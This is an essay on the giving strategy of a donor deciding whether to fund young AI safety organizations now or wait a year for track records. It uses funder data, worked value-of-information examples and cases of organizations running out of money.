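# Waiting for AI Safety Organizations to Build Track Records Before Giving

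## How young AI safety organizations are funded and judged

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Small nonprofits funded by grants and donations do much of this work, and some are very young. Suppose a donor has $100,000 to give to the field, and two organizations, each a year old, ask for it. One tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the other trains people for jobs in AI policy. Both have sensible plans, but neither has many results yet. The donor can pick one now, or keep the money for a year and then reconsider.

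If she waits, she may learn which of the two organizations does good work, but one of them may shut down in the meantime, perhaps because it lacked her $100,000. How much that should worry her depends a good deal on who else funds such organizations and on what anyone can tell about them when they are a year old.

### What the organizations do and who pays them

Timaeus does research on how neural networks acquire their structure during training. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures what AI models can do on their own. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy works on policy, and MATS Research trains new researchers by pairing them with mentors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends grants of between $276,000 and $572,000 for all four. Research divides further into agendas, which are lines of work that several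 people or organizations pursue. One agenda is interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model.

Most AI safety funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest with rough figures as of November 1, puts Coefficient's 2025 AI safety grants at $409 million. The other funders with a 2025 figure in its main table total less than $160 million. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, accounts for about $60 million of that.

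The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which a panel of evaluators recommends how Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, should spend his money. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of that as AI funding. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026, and the main round grew to $63.13 million.

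Manifund is much smaller. It runs a public website where anyone can post or fund a proposal. It also gives budgets to "regrantors", people from the field who make grants at their own discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 such grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000.

An individual with $100,000 can give through Manifund or give the money to a fund, but advice is harder to get for a donation of that size. Longview's advisory service is for donors who give at least $1 million a year, and its private funds are for those who give more than $100,000. Coefficient looks for partners who give over $250,000 a year. She will probably have to judge the two organizations herself or follow someone else's judgment.

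### First grants and the wait for them

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, typically prefers to start with a grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. It then considers a renewal, possibly a larger one, once it has more evidence of success. It prefers to leave projects under $200,000 a year to other funders. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research had a wider range, from $50,000 to $5 million, and set a higher bar for new organizations than for other applicants.

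Other funders make small grants. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, makes seed grants to organizations with little or no track record. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, also makes small early grants. Its parent, EA Funds, points out in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that established organizations needed small grants to get started before they could receive large ones. The terms below for BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund come from Manifund's bulletin.

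| Funder and program | Usual size | Length | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, governance call | $200,000 to $2 million a year (first grant) | 1 to 2 years | Up to 3 weeks for a first reply; up to 3 more, after a full proposal, to learn whether an investigation begins |
| Coefficient Giving, technical call | $50,000 to $5 million | 6 months to 2 years for a project | 2 weeks for a first reply; about 2 months from the full proposal to a decision |
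| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Median about $240,000 in 2025 | Not stated | 6 to 8 months for the whole round |
| BlueDot Impact, seed grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 6 to 12 months | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | Not stated | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present |
| Manifund, regrants | Average about $15,000 | Not stated | Sometimes days |

The SFF median covers every recipient, including some that are decades old, so it is a poor guide to first grants. The waits given for Coefficient and SFF are targets and estimates, and an applicant with an awkward legal status or a slow referee may wait longer.

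These waits matter because of runway, which is how long an organization can operate on the money it has. A group with $120,000 in the bank that spends $10,000 a month has a runway of one year. If it hopes an SFF round will pay for its second year, it has to apply four to six months into its first, with at most a few months of work to show. SFF makes faster "speculation grants" ahead of its rounds, which eases the problem somewhat. An organization that approaches a donor when it is a year old may well be at the end of its first grant.

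Coefficient Giving has recently become faster and more willing to help start new organizations. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations, opened in September 2026. According to Manifund, it offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage and $2 million to $20 million at the next. Founders whose work goes well can ask for more before the first money runs out. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions an initial $10 million, approved 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, which is a track record of a kind, though not in AI safety.

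It isn't obvious whether money or good applicants are scarcer. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025), who is Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, attributed the field's gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications, which Coefficient and other funders do not receive for most of the work they would like to see done. The situation looks different for small grants. grantmaking.ai, a new program at Manifund, had $1 million to give away in the summer of 2026 and drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money went to 33 projects, at about $30,000 each. So a large funder can be short of organizations worth granting millions to while plenty of people with respectable smaller plans go unfunded. A donor with $100,000 is much closer in scale to the smaller plans.

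### What a donor can look at

Before an organization has results, a donor can look at its founders and plan, and ask other people what they think of both. *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* describes organizations at this early stage, so a donor reading it learns mostly what they intend to do. They came from the first winter program of Catalyze, a London incubator, and some already had initial funding from the incubator's own network of seed funders.

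In the first screening for its governance call, Coefficient Giving focuses on whether applicants have a plausible account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk, have managed similar projects or show promise of doing so, and have good strategic judgment. For research projects, it prefers a leader who has already produced high-quality research. It will consider people without that history if the project is promising and tightly defined, and it suggests that named advisers with relevant expertise can help. It typically reserves unrestricted funding for organizations with a proven record whose plans resemble their past successes.

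Regrantors publish their reasons for making grants, and some of these are forecasts based almost entirely on opinions of the people involved. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, in April 2026. His comments on Manifund emphasize the competence of the person running it, and he says his colleagues' opinions influenced him heavily. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to another small research team after asking several people he trusts and hearing only good things. Ethan Perez relied on past results when he gave $100,000 to Forethought, which studies how the world might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. Forethought's work had already changed his own by raising research areas that he and some of his collaborators had not considered or prioritized.

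Donors without such contacts can use some public information. *Find funding fast* describes a directory of AI safety projects that lists each one's funding needs, theory of impact, references, endorsements and team history. Most of this information, however, is someone's opinion of what the project will do.

Once an organization has worked for a while, donors have more evidence to judge it by. They can check whether other researchers build on a research group's papers, or whether anyone uses the software or tests a group makes. For example, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, Neuronpedia, a tool for interpretability research, began as a $2,500 proposal and became infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Manifund tells this story to attract regrantors, so it has reason to pick a success. Donors can also check whether a government adopted a policy organization's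 proposals, though it is hard to tell whether the government would have done so anyway. For a training program, they can see where the alumni work.

These results also arrive at different speeds. In a year, the model-testing group in the example could publish two or three reports, and an AI company could start using its tests. The training program might have run one course. Its alumni would be looking for jobs, and no one would know for years whether they were good at AI policy. A donor who waits a year will therefore learn more about the testing group than about the training program, and she should be careful not to prefer the testing group merely because its results arrive sooner.

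### What a donor learns by waiting

An organization's track record is what it has visibly produced and what followed from that work. Neuronpedia's track record is the tool and the laboratories' adoption of it. A track record does not include the founders' degrees or their friends' praise, though these may predict one.

The donor wants a track record because it might reduce her evaluation error, the gap between how good she thinks an organization is and how good it actually is. Suppose she believes the testing group will do twice as much good per dollar as the training program, but the reverse is true. If she funds the testing group, her donation does half the good it could have done. Evaluation errors do not always lead to a worse choice. If she overrates both organizations by the same amount, she still picks the better one, though she may wrongly pass over a third that never wrote to her.

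Whether waiting reduces the error depends on where the new information comes from. Suppose another funder has already paid for the testing group's second year. Its reports will come out, and she can read them even if she gives nothing. What a donor learns over time regardless of her own gift is called exogenous learning. Now suppose the training program cannot run its first course without her $100,000. If she gives, she can see in a year how the course went, but if she waits, there will be no course to learn from. What a donor learns only because her own gift paid for it is called endogenous learning.

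A donor who waits gets only exogenous learning, the information that would emerge without her grant. She misses the endogenous learning that her grant would make possible. This is easy to overlook because people tend to assume next year's track record will exist whether or not they give.

### Waiting to learn and waiting to earn

People who advise donors to wait often argue both that the donor will know more later and that her money will have grown. These benefits are largely independent. If she invests $100,000 at 5 percent, she will have $105,000 in a year, even if she reads nothing about either organization. If she instead leaves the money in a current account and spends the year finding out that she was about to fund the wrong one, she will still have $100,000, but it will do more good.

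A little notation keeps them apart. Let G be the gift, r the return on a year's investment, and q the good that she can expect per dollar from the organization she picks. Then

- giving now does G × q(now) of good;
- giving in a year does G × (1 + r) × q(later).

Waiting to earn helps through r, and waiting to learn helps by making q(later) higher than q(now), because the donor picks better. But q(later) falls if the work matters most in the coming year, or if new donors who made their money at AI companies have funded the best opportunities by then. Either would count against both kinds of waiting.

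Learning can justify waiting to give even when investment returns don't, because the gain from learning can be much larger. Suppose a dollar does 10 percent less good next year than it does now. If a donor invests $100,000 at a 5 percent return, her $105,000 next year will do only as much good as $94,500 would today. But if she learns during the year that another organization does twice as much good per dollar as the one she would have chosen, her $100,000 will do 1.8 times as much good as if she had given it now, even without any return. If she learns nothing that changes her mind, waiting without a return reduces the good she does by 10 percent.

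Waiting to learn and waiting to earn also fail under different conditions. A donor who is already sure of her choice gains nothing by waiting to learn, though she might still wait to earn investment returns. Those returns don't depend on whether the two organizations survive the year, but her chance to learn from their work does, since an organization that closes in March will have no results to show her in December.

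## The case for waiting until results are visible

Suppose other funders have already paid for the second year of both the testing group and the training program, so both will still exist in twelve months whatever the donor does. Suppose also that her $100,000 will do as much good then as it would now. Then she loses nothing by waiting a year, and if the organization she favored disappoints her, she will still have the money to give to the other.

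Both assumptions favor waiting. Many young organizations need early money to survive, and a year's delay may matter a great deal in AI safety. But setting survival and delay aside makes it possible to calculate what the donor gains from learning alone.

### What a year of evidence is worth

Decision analysts call this gain the value of information, meaning how much better the donor can expect her decision to turn out if she learns something before making it.

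Here is how it works with invented figures. Each organization has a 0.3 probability of being productive. A productive organization does 10 units of good with $100,000, and an unproductive one does 1 unit. The donor can't tell today which is which, so if she gives now she can expect the same from either:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.70 units.

If she waits a year, she will see whether each organization has had a good result, such as an AI company adopting the testing group's tests. A productive organization has a 0.7 probability of a good result in that time, and an unproductive one has a 0.2 probability, because weak organizations sometimes get lucky. The overall probability of a good result is therefore 0.35 (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2). If an organization has a good result, the probability that it is productive rises to 0.6 (0.21 out of 0.35), and a gift to it does 6.40 units of good on average.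 If it doesn't, that probability falls to about 0.14, and a gift does 2.25 units on average.

| After a year | Probability | What the donor does | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a good result | 0.1225 | Picks either | 6.40 |
| Only one has a good result | 0.4550 | Picks that one | 6.40 |
| Neither has a good result | 0.4225 | Picks either | 2.25 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives about 4.65 units. The value of information is the difference between 4.65 and 3.70, or 0.95 units, so the same $100,000 does about 26 percent more good. In general terms,

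value of information = E[max E(u | s)] − max E(u).

Here u is the good that a gift to a given organization would do, s is the evidence the donor will have after a year, and E is an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability. "Max" means she picks the organization with the highest expected value. In the first term she picks after seeing s, with the outer E averaging over everything she might see, while in the second she picks without it. The difference can't be negative as long as the evidence is free and she interprets it correctly, since she could ignore it and choose as she would have today.

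With perfect evidence, she would fund a productive organization whenever there was one. The probability that at least one of the two is productive is 0.51, so she could expect 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 1 = 5.59 units. Perfect evidence is therefore worth 1.89 units, twice as much as imperfect evidence.

Waiting changes her choice only if the organization she would have picked has no good result and the other one does. The probability of this is about 0.23, and when it happens, she gains more than 4 units by switching. Otherwise, she could have given the money a year earlier and done as well. Waiting raises her chance of funding a productive organization from 30 percent to about 40 percent, so she is still more likely to fund an unproductive one.

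She gains nothing by waiting if no result could change her choice. Suppose she started with a probability of 0.8 that the testing group is productive and kept her estimate for the training program at 0.3. A year without a good result would lower her estimate for the testing group to 0.6, and a good result would raise her estimate for the training program to 0.6. Even if both happened, the estimates would only be equal and she would have no reason to switch, so she might as well give to the testing group now. Waiting makes sense for donors who are torn between organizations, or who would be if they looked harder.

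Having more organizations to choose from also makes waiting more valuable. With five candidates instead of two, and the same probabilities for each, a donor who gives now still expects 3.70 units, because she has no results to compare. If she waits, she can expect about 5.92. Her expected total can't exceed 6.40 however many organizations she adds, because two in five of those with a good result are unproductive and she can't tell which.

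All of this depends on how much better productive organizations are at producing good results than unproductive ones. If both had the same chance, the donor would learn nothing from the results. A comment on the LessWrong page of Zach Stein-Perlman, who does research on philanthropic priorities, warns that judging a past grant is often as hard as judging an application. (LessWrong is an online forum where people in AI safety discuss their work.)

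The gain from waiting shrinks each year, so accepting this argument once doesn't commit a donor to waiting forever. Suppose each organization gets a second year with the same chance of a good result, independent of the first. Choosing after two years is worth about 5.00 units, so the second year adds only 0.36 units, compared with 0.95 for the first. Later years add even less, since the total can never exceed 5.59. If delay has any real downside, the donor will reach a point where another year isn't worth it, and with these figures she could easily reach it after one.

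### Keeping the option open

Waiting a year is worth something only because charities don't usually return gifts. If the testing group would return her $100,000 on request, the donor could give it now, watch what happened, and move whatever remained to the training program if that turned out better. Economists who study irreversible investments, such as a dam that floods a valley, treat the freedom to decide later as a valuable option that the investor gives up by going ahead. A project can therefore be worth more than it costs and still be worth postponing. In the example, a gift today does 3.70 units of good, but the donor still does better to wait.

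The *Investing to give report* (2020) from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argues that a donor who waits loses only the option of giving today, while a donor who gives now loses every other option. The donor who waits can also learn more about when to give, and may decide to give in three or eight years rather than one. This argument is strong if the opportunities last, but weaker if a good organization might close before she gives, because she would then lose the option of funding it.

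Donors interested in AI safety had to decide whether to give early or wait when Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. When he launched his campaign, Pelosi hadn't said whether she would retire. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman, an alignment researcher, put the probability that she would at 60 percent. He recommended giving on launch day anyway, but noted that a donation would look much better in hindsight if she retired. Some readers waited, which he considers quite reasonable. Pelosi did retire, and he then encouraged them to give.

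Whether they were right to wait depends on what a launch-day gift was worth. For another candidate, Alex Bores, Neyman guessed that donations in the first 24 hours were about 20 percent better than later ones because they help a campaign get good press. Suppose the same applied to Wiener, and that a gift to him would have been useless if Pelosi had stayed. With a 60 percent chance that she would retire, a launch-day gift was worth 0.6 × 1.2, or 0.72, of a gift made after she retired. A donor who waited had a 60 percent chance of making that later gift and a 40 percent chance of spending the money elsewhere. Waiting was better if her next-best use of the money was at least 30 percent as good as giving to Wiener with Pelosi out of the race, which was probably true for most donors.

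These were very good conditions for waiting. The news would come whether or not anyone donated, it would be unambiguous, and Wiener would still be around afterward. The donor with $100,000 can expect much less clear evidence from the training program.

The option of giving to nobody also matters, particularly if a bad grant can do harm. Safety research can speed up AI development, and a clumsy policy group can make legislators less willing to listen to the next one. If an unproductive organization does 2 units of harm with $100,000 instead of 1 unit of good, and the other figures stay the same, giving now is worth only 1.60 units. After a year, a gift to an organization with a good result is worth 5.20 units. A gift to one without a good result does slightly more harm than good on average, so the donor keeps her money if neither organization has a good result. Waiting is worth 3.00 units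 overall, nearly twice as much as giving now. In the original example, it was worth only 26 percent more. A donor who thinks some AI safety work makes things worse therefore has much more reason to wait than one who thinks the worst organizations merely waste money.

### Better knowledge and better opportunities

Besides learning more about the two existing organizations, the donor might wait because something better could come along. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes between a donor getting better at recognizing good opportunities and the opportunities themselves getting better or worse.

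MacAskill is fairly optimistic that donors will learn more over time. In the two decades before he wrote, researchers ran many more randomized trials of social programs, and new evaluators such as GiveWell began comparing charities rigorously. For nearly all donors this learning was exogenous, meaning that it came from other people's work, and it cost them almost nothing. Since a donor is unlikely to know less in the future than she does now, MacAskill thinks the prospect of learning more should generally favor giving later. He makes an exception for endogenous learning, which comes from the donor's own actions, such as funding a new nonprofit.

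He also gives figures to show that better knowledge can increase a donor's impact far more than investment returns can. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a donor's money grows to 4.3 times its value in thirty years. He cites an estimate that a charity distributing bednets saves a life for about $3,500, while the US government spends about $7 million to save one more life at home. A donor who was about to fund lifesaving programs in the United States could do 2,000 times as much good if she learned about bednets first and funded them instead. Investment returns would take far longer than thirty years to match that gain.

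That comparison is between very different kinds of work, though, and the donor with $100,000 has already chosen AI safety. A testing group and a training program could differ far less, and she has no measure like the cost of saving a life to compare them by. In the invented example, a productive organization is ten times as good as an unproductive one. That is far less than 2,000, but it still makes a year of imperfect evidence worth a quarter of her gift.

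MacAskill describes a strategy for changing opportunities that he calls "watch then pounce". The donor invests her money, watches for an unusually good opportunity, and funds it fully when it appears. He assumes the best opportunity today is worth 1, and that each year there is a 10 percent chance that a new one worth 2 turns up. If it doesn't, the best existing opportunity becomes 20 percent less valuable. After seven years, the probability that a new opportunity has appeared is 52 percent, so the strategy is worth 0.52 × 2, or 1.04, slightly more than giving now.

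The figure of 1.04 is too low, because it leaves out what the donor does if nothing turns up. She still has her money after seven years, and she can give it to the best existing opportunity. By then that is worth only 0.21, and there is a 48 percent chance that she will need it, so it adds about 0.10. The strategy is therefore worth about 1.14. The same correction for other lengths of time gives these values, where giving now is worth 1:

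| Longest the donor will wait | Without the fallback gift | With the fallback gift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 3 years | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 5 years | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| 7 years | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| 10 years | 1.30 | 1.34 |

Including the fallback gift shortens the wait needed for watching and pouncing to beat giving now from seven years to five. But a donor prepared to wait only one or three years still does worse than one who gives immediately. For a one-year wait to be worthwhile, the chance of a new opportunity would have to be above about 17 percent. MacAskill also assumes that the new opportunity is worth 2 whenever it arrives, which a donor who thinks AI safety work is most valuable in the next few years shouldn't accept. His figures therefore make a decent case for patience in a slow-moving field, but they offer little support for a short wait when opportunities are losing a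 fifth of their value every year.

The donor in the earlier example is in a better position. After one year, she has a 58 percent chance of finding an organization with a good result. If she finds one, her gift is worth 1.7 times what she could expect by giving today, and if she doesn't, it is worth 0.6 times as much. She can benefit from a short wait because both organizations already exist and are about to produce evidence. A donor waiting for an organization that hasn't been founded yet could wait a long time.

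### Estimates of the gain

Founders Pledge tried to estimate the benefit of a much longer wait. It imagined a member named Mary, who has $1 million and wants to do as much good as possible over the long term. She can give now, or invest in index funds for ten years and then give. To compare the two, Founders Pledge multiplied together the investment return, a factor for the risk that the money never reaches a good cause, and the change in how cost-effective the best opportunities are.

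It concluded that Mary had a 70 percent chance of doing more good by waiting, and that she would do nine times as much good on average. The 90 percent interval for that multiple ran from 0.1, which would mean losing nine tenths of the good she could have done, to nearly 40. Outcomes near the top of that range pull up the average.

Waiting wins in most cases mainly because an index fund would typically double Mary's money in ten years, before inflation. On average, waiting would make her gift nine times as good, mostly because Founders Pledge might find much better things to fund, chiefly through exogenous learning. Most of the experts it surveyed thought that such learning would do more than anything else to improve the opportunities it could find over the decade. Many saw a meaningful chance that it would make those opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective.

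That favors waiting, but the survey is weak evidence for a number as large as nine. The experts disagreed with one another, and Founders Pledge acknowledges important limitations in its sample and methods. It also thinks it somewhat plausible that the best opportunities will get worse, because new donors may fund them first. It does not confidently claim that waiting is better, and recommends only that its members consider making waiting part of their giving.

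In the same exercise for donors who want to benefit people alive today, the average multiple was 2.1, and waiting did more good in half of cases. Founders Pledge thinks the lower figure probably reflects how much researchers already know about global health and development, which leaves less to learn. By that reasoning, a donor to a field as young as AI safety should have plenty to gain from waiting. But Mary can move her money to a different cause after ten years, whereas a donor committed to AI safety can't benefit from discovering a better cause. The AI safety donor is also considering a wait of only one year, in which she can learn only a fraction of what Mary might.

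Founders Pledge also left out what it calls investment-like giving, which works mainly by making more money or people available for later work. The training program in the example clearly counts, since it exists to produce people who can work on AI policy. A seed grant to the testing group might also count, if the group uses the money to become an organization that can use much larger sums well. Founders Pledge thinks such gifts could in principle grow in value as fast as an investment, or faster, and benefit just as much from what people learn in the meantime. The ninefold figure compares waiting with an immediate gift that has none of these advantages, so a donor choosing between waiting and funding a young organization can't apply it directly.

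A smaller and more usable estimate comes from an online discussion about whether people who own shares in AI companies should sell them and donate the proceeds now. One commenter gave an example with invented numbers. Suppose you value a dollar for your favorite project today as much as $1.70 for it in a year. If you could fund only that project, you should wait only if you expected to earn more than 70 percent on your money. But next year you will be free to fund something else, and you may have found a much better project by then. If you value $1.40 that you can give to anything next year as much as $1.70 that must go to your current favorite, you should wait if you expect to earn more than 40 percent.

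So the freedom to change your mind adds about 21 percent to the value of next year's money, close to the 26 percent in the example of the two organizations. That makes a real difference, but hardly anyone can count on a 40 percent return in a year. On these numbers, an ordinary donor with savings in an index fund should give now, and only someone with very high hopes for her AI shares should wait. A donor who expects a dollar to lose much less of its value over the year could reach the opposite conclusion by the same arithmetic.

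Another commenter in the same discussion expected donors to be noticeably wiser in a year and to regret some of the gifts they make today. They thought this effect was substantial, but not large enough to outweigh the arguments for giving soon. They also regretted putting a good part of their own wealth into a donor-advised fund a year earlier. Such a fund lets a donor take the tax benefit immediately and choose recipients later, but it can pay out only to registered charities, not to a political campaign such as Scott Wiener's. The commenter had since decided that the best opportunities were outside registered charities.

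A donor-advised fund limits what a donor can support later, but it is also the standard answer to the fear that if she waits, she will spend the money on herself. MacAskill suggests one for that reason. In *Give Later*, the economist Vivalt, who came to favor a fund that invests now and gives strategically later, also supports putting the money in a donor-advised fund now, partly because people who plan to donate later may change their minds. The donor has to decide whether she trusts her future generosity less than her present idea of what is worth funding. If she is sure she will only ever want to support registered charities, the fund takes away very little flexibility.

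A reply to the regretful commenter argued instead that putting money into the fund had postponed the decision, and that someone who had tried to give it away that year might have studied the options harder and noticed the better ones at the time. Even *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that argued for giving later in *If More Now, Less Later*, conceded that donors may learn from early gifts how to choose later ones. MacAskill made a further case for saving in 2026, and *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* answers that giving now provides information and practice. A donor who waits doesn't get that practice, so she needs another way to make herself pay attention. She could write down now which of the two organizations she would fund and what would change her mind, then read the testing group's reports as they come out and ask the training program what its alumni are doing.

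## The case for funding organizations before they have results

A donor can read the testing group's reports next year only if someone pays people to write them. So far in the example, other funders have paid, but in practice they may not.

The argument for giving early is that producing results costs money, and young organizations have few places to get it. Those that close or never open leave nothing to judge, so a donor who waits for a track record may lose the information she was waiting for. MacAskill accepts the core of this argument in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, where he makes an exception for new nonprofits. He adds that a donor can also gain access to organizations by giving.

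Most people would accept each of these steps in general, but they disagree about how often good organizations go unfunded and how much a donor loses when one does.

### What a track record costs

Most of the cost is salaries. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions and helps people around the world become AI safety researchers, made an emergency appeal in 2025 for $954,800, enough for about a year. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, $691,200 of that was pay for eight full-time staff, and the rest was for expenses such as research software, conference travel and overhead. The full budget comes to roughly $119,000 per staff member, so the donor's $100,000 would fund one person at Apart for ten months.

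Her gift could therefore pay for a very small group's first year or fill the last gap in a larger budget, but it couldn't keep an eight-person organization open by itself. The argument for early giving applies best when she is a pivotal donor, meaning that her gift decides whether an organization continues.

Some results are much cheaper. One grantmaker describes paying about £10,000 for someone to spend six months learning the field. That person then wrote the third most upvoted piece of research at the time on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety work. Upvotes are a crude measure, but £10,000 is a small amount to pay to find out that someone can do research.

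Young organizations can rarely earn this money by selling something, so they depend on grants. Apart says that money for specific research projects is fairly easy to find, and that groups with a single technical agenda can raise money more easily. It relied mainly on three funders for its general work of bringing people into the field. If that is typical, the training program in the example is more likely to run out of money than the testing group. Its results also take longer to arrive, so waiting for evidence is riskier with the training program.

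Organizations can go short of money even though Coefficient Giving expects to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, because somebody has to investigate each grant. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient, says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account "for another year". A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe, and named five well-known organizations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient replied that even an organization it likes can have a funding gap. The organization may want money from other funders, or the extra work may fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may also have funded it recently and have no time to look again, or may not have reached it in the queue.

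Only one of those reasons concerns how good the extra work would be. The five organizations are all established, though, and can probably survive a wait, while a group with four months of money left might not.

Evaluators elsewhere are short of time too. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) says that when he recommended grants for SFF, he put in far more than the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. An unknown organization presumably does worse under those conditions than one with familiar names attached.

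However, large funders do pay for some organizations to start. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, including seed funding for new research organizations. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now also headhunts founders for projects it wants to exist. Those founders don't need the donor's $100,000, so the argument for early giving applies to founders Coefficient hasn't sought out.

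### How organizations run out of money

Apart gave itself 21 days to raise money and warned that it might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically. It had confidently expected the Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, to support it again, but that fund was short of money too. Apart also admits to planning its growth as if its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. Yet Apart already had results. Its researchers had presented at the main machine learning conferences, and people from its programs had gone on to jobs at METR and Anthropic.

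Apart survived, and Founders Pledge later granted it $200,000 for a six-month task force that tests AI models for manipulation. So donors who were unsure about Apart in 2025 now have more of its work to look at.

Arkose was a young nonprofit that tried to get experienced machine learning researchers involved in AI safety, mostly by emailing people who had published at leading conferences and offering them a call. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. *Arkose is closing* reports that the nonprofit applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work, and several minor ones, and got little or no feedback. With little time before its money ran out and no idea what funders disliked, Arkose decided to close rather than guess at what to change.

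Arkose reported that 78 percent of the people who gave feedback on its calls said the conversation had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52 percent of those it called gave feedback, so the figure represents about 126 people, or four in ten of those it spoke to. They also answered immediately after the call, when it is easy to be encouraging. A reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or later research, which is what a donor would want to know. Another year of funding could have paid someone to find out. A donor who was waiting to see whether Arkose was excellent or nearly useless will probably never learn.

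Other organizations never open. A founder with a mortgage may not quit a well-paid job while her grant application is still pending, and quitting is riskier still if the funder won't commit to a second year. One participant in the online discussion about selling AI company shares had stopped working on AI safety because the pay outside the leading AI companies was too low. An organization that waits six months to hear about a grant also can't offer anyone a contract in the meantime, so the person it wanted to hire may take another job. It's hard to say how common either problem is, because projects that never start usually leave no public record.

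Even grants meant to arrive quickly, such as SFF's speculation grants, can be delayed. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong told Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF had blocked these grants to advocacy organizations after about 25 of them had heard that the money was coming. He guessed that between $3 million and $10 million was delayed. Habryka helped build SFF's grant process and is now planning an alternative to it, so he isn't a neutral source. Still, a small organization that had hired staff because of such a promise would be in real trouble.

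Asking for money also takes time away from the work that donors want to see. Austin Chen, who has applied to SFF for two organizations, calls its application the most complicated he has come across. Applicants fill out several forms and explain why they need money quickly, even if they don't, because they can't enter the main round without a speculation grant. If two people run an organization and one spends half her time on applications, a quarter of their working time this year goes to raising money for the next. The donor then sees a thinner record than they could have produced with a secure budget.

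### The example with closures

Now suppose that nobody has paid for the second year of either the testing group or the training program. Without the donor's money, each has a 50% chance of surviving the year, regardless of how good it is or whether the other survives. If she gives now, the organization she picks stays open, and she can expect 3.70 units of good, as before. If she waits and both close, she has to spend the money elsewhere, where it does only 1 unit of good.

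| After a year | Probability | What the donor does | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 0.25 | Compares their results and picks | 4.65 |
| One survives | 0.50 | Funds the survivor | 3.70 |
| Neither survives | 0.25 | Gives elsewhere | 1.00 |

Waiting is therefore worth 3.26 units, about 12 percent less than giving now. When both organizations were certain to survive, waiting was worth 26 percent more than giving now.

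A donor who waits a year may find that neither organization has survived, and the risk of closures also makes what she learns less useful. If only one survives, she will fund it whatever its results, because even without a good result a gift to it does 2.25 units of good on average, compared with 1 for her alternative. The year of evidence helps her only if both survive for her to compare, which happens one time in four.

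If each organization survives with probability s, then

value of waiting = 4.65s² + 3.70 × 2s(1 − s) + 1 × (1 − s)².

This equals 3.70 when s is about 0.63, so the risk of closure justifies giving now only if she thinks each organization has more than about a 37% chance of closing within the year without her donation. At a survival probability of 0.8, waiting is worth 4.20 units and is clearly better.

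A lot also depends on what else she could fund. The figure of 1 unit assumes that if both organizations close, she'll find nothing better than an unproductive one. But new organizations keep appearing, and if she can do more than about 2.4 units of good elsewhere next year, waiting wins even when half of the organizations close. If she can always find a newcomer as promising as these two are now, waiting is worth 4.56 units. She might regret losing the training program, but she wouldn't need it. The case for early giving is therefore strongest for an organization that would be hard to replace, perhaps because few people have the founders' skills or because nobody else is attempting the same work. (Somebody also has to give those newcomers their first grants.)

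### Learning that someone has to pay for

One commenter expected donors to be noticeably wiser in a year. Another participant agreed, but thought this would be mainly because people would have done things in the meantime that were worth learning from. The more donors spend this year, the more there will be to learn from. People other than the donor can also learn from a gift, especially if it supports a promising new area that they are skeptical of or don't know enough about.

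If all donors spent 2027 waiting for evidence, they would probably know little more in 2028. But a donor with $100,000 could withhold her money and still learn nearly everything the field learns that year, because other funders spend thousands of times as much as she can give. She would miss only the evidence that her own grant would produce, such as whether a training program can fill a course and teach it well. That evidence matters a good deal if she is deciding whether to fund the program, but hardly at all if she is judging whether interpretability research is promising.

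Another commenter advises a donor to list the beliefs that would radically change her strategy if she revised them, and then look for projects that would reduce her uncertainty about them, rather than assume she'll learn something from whatever she funds. Suppose she doubts that a short course can get people into AI policy jobs. Funding the first course is a direct way to find out, provided she makes sure that someone keeps track of the students. If she doubts that AI policy work achieves anything, she won't learn much from funding one more course.

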